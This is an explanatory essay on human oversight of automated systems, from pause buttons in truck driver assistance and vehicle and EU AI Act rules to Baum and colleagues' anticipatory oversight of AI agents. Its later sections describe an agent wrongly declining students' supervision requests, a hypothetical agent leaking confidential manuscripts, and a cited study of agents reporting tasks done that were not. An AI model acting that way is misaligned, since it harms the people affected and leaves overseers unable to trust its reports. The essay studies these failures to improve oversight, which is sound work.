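| 1 | Pauses the system | Stops automatic parking until a group of children has passed |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes one decision | Steers the car past a construction site |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the present case | Has the car drive more slowly through beautiful scenery |
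| 4 | Changes something to see what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to find out whether the alarm was necessary |
| 5 | Makes a change that takes effect over a longer period | Reduces garden watering for several days |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes | Delays household appliances until the sun is out |

He derived this ranking from a psychological theory of action rather than from experiments. It still suggests a sensible rule for designers: a person should not have to take over the task or change a setting when a pause is enough.

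People also need to know when an intervention begins and ends, and they must be able to start, stop and undo it quickly. The self-resetting buttons that Goedicke and colleagues describe would suit the truck. The pause button could stay down while the assistant is off and spring up when it comes back on, so the driver could check by touch whether the assistant is on.

If drivers press the button at every junction, the assistant needs a permanent change. Herrmann suggests that it could use location data to switch itself off at junctions, with a clear warning to the driver. A record of interventions can therefore help designers find recurring faults, which workarounds tend to hide. Herrmann also thinks employees should leave comments explaining why they intervened. Compulsory comments would bring back the burden that seems to have deterred the Polish counsellors. Recording the time and place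 automatically would provide much of the same information without any effort from the user.

The automatic return can cause problems. If the pause is too short, the assistant may brake just as another car pulls in, while a pause that is too long leaves the truck unprotected. Herrmann also considers letting a system end a person's intervention if it might lead to danger. This would be a mistake when the person is reacting to a hazard the system has not detected.

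Even a good button will not help if an employer punishes people for using it. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI's result only if their organisation protects or encourages such decisions. He also acknowledges that the idea is difficult to test because no complete intervention interface exists yet. He thinks laboratory studies are hard because interventions respond to exceptional problems that researchers cannot anticipate or reproduce. This seems too pessimistic for the truck. Researchers could stage merging cars in a simulator and compare how long the assistant stays off when drivers have an ordinary switch and when they have a pause button.

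### What the rules test

Regulators have mostly required that people can intervene and that systems keep them attentive. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers the approval of vehicles with Level 2 driver assistance. Its introduction recognises that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and supervise it less. Cars must therefore monitor drivers' engagement by checking that their hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. The car must come to a stop if the driver ignores its warnings. The introduction acknowledges that such monitoring cannot directly detect whether a driver's mind is wandering.

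The driver must also have a way to "safely override or deactivate the system at any time". The regulation defines an override as a temporary intervention, which fits Herrmann's idea, and requires the system's actions to remain controllable given the driver's likely reaction time. These general requirements protect her ability to intervene, but not necessarily her willingness to do so. Even a cap on steering force might not protect that willingness, since a force that any adult can manage may still deter small corrections.

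The requirement that most directly addresses discouragement is that manufacturers must have strategies to avoid over-reliance. They demonstrate this by meeting the rules on how the car informs, monitors and warns its driver, not by measuring what owners do after several months. UNECE also requires manufacturers to monitor the systems in service. Its definition of a "safety-critical occurrence" covers collisions that injure someone or set off an airbag or similar protection. A driver's habit of not correcting the car would count only once it contributed to such a collision.

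In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a version of these rules that permits previously restricted features. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) warns in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that this could allow risky technology. Under an April proposal that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as under review, cars travelling at up to 130 kilometres an hour on motorway-like roads would not have to ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel. Drivers who took their hands off would no longer feel through the wheel what the car was about to do.

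The US insurers' institute IIHS addresses discouragement more directly. It marks a system down in its safeguard ratings if lane centring switches off when the driver steers within the lane. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) explains that this can discourage drivers from being physically involved, which can help keep their minds on the road. In this first round, published in March 2024, one of the 14 systems was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. GM's system and both of Tesla's failed the lane centring requirement. The Tesla software tested predated the December 2023 recall.

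The testers covered the cars' cameras, looked away from the road and held a foam block the size of a phone, then timed the warnings. These tests assessed the cars' features but did not measure how the features changed drivers' behaviour over time. The overall ratings are also a poor guide to whether a system discourages drivers from intervening, because they combine so many features. GM's system was one of the two rated marginal, although it failed on lane centring. Both of Ford's systems were rated poor, even though Ford owners had stood out in the institute's survey for staying willing to steer.

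Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Baum and colleagues set out, overseers must be able to understand and monitor the system, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. Article 14 also requires that they be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

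The manager who lets the software reject an applicant because he stammers has most of these abilities. If the form deters her from using them, one could argue that she is not providing the effective oversight the article requires. But the list does not require anyone to measure how often people use these abilities. The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Employers could use the delay to find out how often their reviewers correct the mistakes they recognise.

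| Rule | On intervening | On over-reliance | Measures how the design changes people's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNECE's Regulation 171 | The driver can override or deactivate the system at any time | The car monitors the driver, warns her and finally stops | No |
| IIHS ratings | Lane centring should stay on while the driver steers | Testers check the monitoring, warnings and emergency response | No, but they penalise a feature that can discourage steering |
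| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can disregard, override or stop the system | Overseers can stay aware of the risk | No |

A regulator could close this gap by asking manufacturers for a comparison like the hypothetical experiment with 200 drivers, or for records of whether owners correct the steering less over time. The regulator has to measure the share of necessary interventions that people make, and weigh it against how often they intervene needlessly. Requiring a minimum number of interventions would be a mistake, because a manufacturer could meet it with a car that steers badly.

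### Setting limits for AI agents in advance

A stop button is of limited use with an AI agent that takes dozens of small actions an hour. If a person has to approve each one, she gains little by delegating, and she may start approving by habit. If she reviews only the overall results, she may notice a harmful pattern too late. In September 2026, Baum and colleagues proposed that such reactive oversight needs to be paired with anticipatory oversight. The person in charge, whom they call the principal, sets the terms before the agent starts, inspects its work afterwards and revises the terms.

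She sets these terms in a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For the research-group leader whose agent kept declining students' requests for supervision, it might look like this:

- *Purposes:* answer routine messages and protect time for research.
- *Limits on what the agent may do:* never send unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- *Considerations to weigh:* supervising students is part of her job, even when they ask at short notice.
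- *Escalation triggers:* ask her before declining a third student in one week.

Suppose the agent would otherwise have declined 14 students in a week. With this trigger, it declines two and then has to ask her, so she learns of the problem while she can still see most of the students, without having to read the several hundred other messages. The agenda thus gives the agent her distal reasons in advance.

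The agenda protects her less well against harms she has not thought of. In another version of the example, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a correspondent has a plausible reason to want it. Each exchange looks sensible, but after half a dozen of them the confidential work is circulating widely. If she had set no limit on manuscripts, she would discover this on inspection only after the recipients had their copies, and revising the agenda would protect only later manuscripts. It therefore makes sense to start with strict limits on anything the agent cannot undo, and relax them as inspection gives her reason to.

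Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology. It must be able to represent the agenda as reasons that allow exceptions, not just as a fixed list of rules. It must keep records that the principal can realistically read, since she could not use a million machine-readable justifications. It must also reliably put her revisions into effect before the next round of inspection.

### Strict answerability

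Even a careful principal will sometimes oversee an agent that does harm. Suppose her agenda was reasonable, but a confidential draft leaks through a kind of exchange that her inspections had never revealed. Baum and colleagues think she still owes the affected collaborator an answer. They call this strict moral answerability, meaning that others can legitimately demand an explanation and justification from her whether or not she was at fault, as with strict liability in law. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse.

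The philosopher Shoemaker objects that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity to avoid it by responding to the reasons against it. If she could not have foreseen the leak, she had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply from their co-author Kiener, who distinguishes the opportunity to act at the moment of harm from the earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. She could not act at the moment of the leak, but she could have taken precautions each time she revised the agenda.

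The reply is convincing if the type of harm is "a leak of confidential work", which any group leader knows she must guard against. It is weaker if the agent causes a kind of harm nobody had imagined. Strict answerability still faces the question of how general the foreseen harm may be, which Vargas's cases also raise for tracing.

Strict answerability is still useful because it separates the collaborator's right to an explanation from whether anyone deserves blame. The principal and the company that provides the agent can both be fully answerable for the same leak. Who should pay compensation is a separate question. The account is also limited to a single person who supervises one or more agents. Baum and colleagues leave out cases where several people share oversight, agents negotiate with each other, or the principal is an institution, so the account does not yet cover large teams of agents.

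### Four points of failure

When better oversight could have prevented a failure, Baum and colleagues look for the fault at four points. The table applies these points to the case of the refused students.

| Failure | What went wrong | Who is mainly at fault or has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never included supervision in the agenda | The principal |
| Translation | She included it, but the software could not represent it as a reason to weigh against others | The provider |
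| Compliance | The software represented it correctly, but the agent did not act on it | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody noticed the pattern in the records | The principal if she did not look properly, the provider if the records were unreadable |

She may be discouraged again at the last of these points. If the weekly records take two hours to read and nine weeks out of ten show no problems, she may stop reading them, just as a driver may stop correcting her car. Blaming her alone would then overlook how the design contributed. Baum and colleagues accept that a principal without support will fail at this task, and they want tools that reduce the work and employers who allow time for it. Escalation triggers carry a similar risk, because an agent that asks her 50 times a day puts her back to approving requests by habit.

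### The illusion of control

Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that their approach might create only an illusion of control. An organisation could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file the reports, and an auditor would find all the right documents, even if none of this affected what the agent does.

They reply that their account cannot prevent this but makes it easier to recognise. A compliance document may be a flat list, without the reasons and exceptions that a real agenda contains. Real inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions, not just producing records. The principal also remains answerable even if she has completed the paperwork.

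The first two points would help an auditor who knows what to look for, though an organisation could learn to produce convincing documents for both. The third gives the principal a motive to take oversight seriously but does not show whether she does. Tests of behaviour would be harder to pass with paperwork. An auditor could change one item in the agenda, such as the priority of students, and check in a trial run whether the agent's decisions change. The auditor could also plant a harmful pattern in a copy of the records and see whether the principal finds it in the time she normally spends on inspection.

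The records need checking against what happened. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which some working agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed. They conclude that current agents do not seem to fully meet their three demands. If a high-risk use needs anticipatory oversight that the technology cannot yet support, they think organisations should postpone that use rather than lower the standard.
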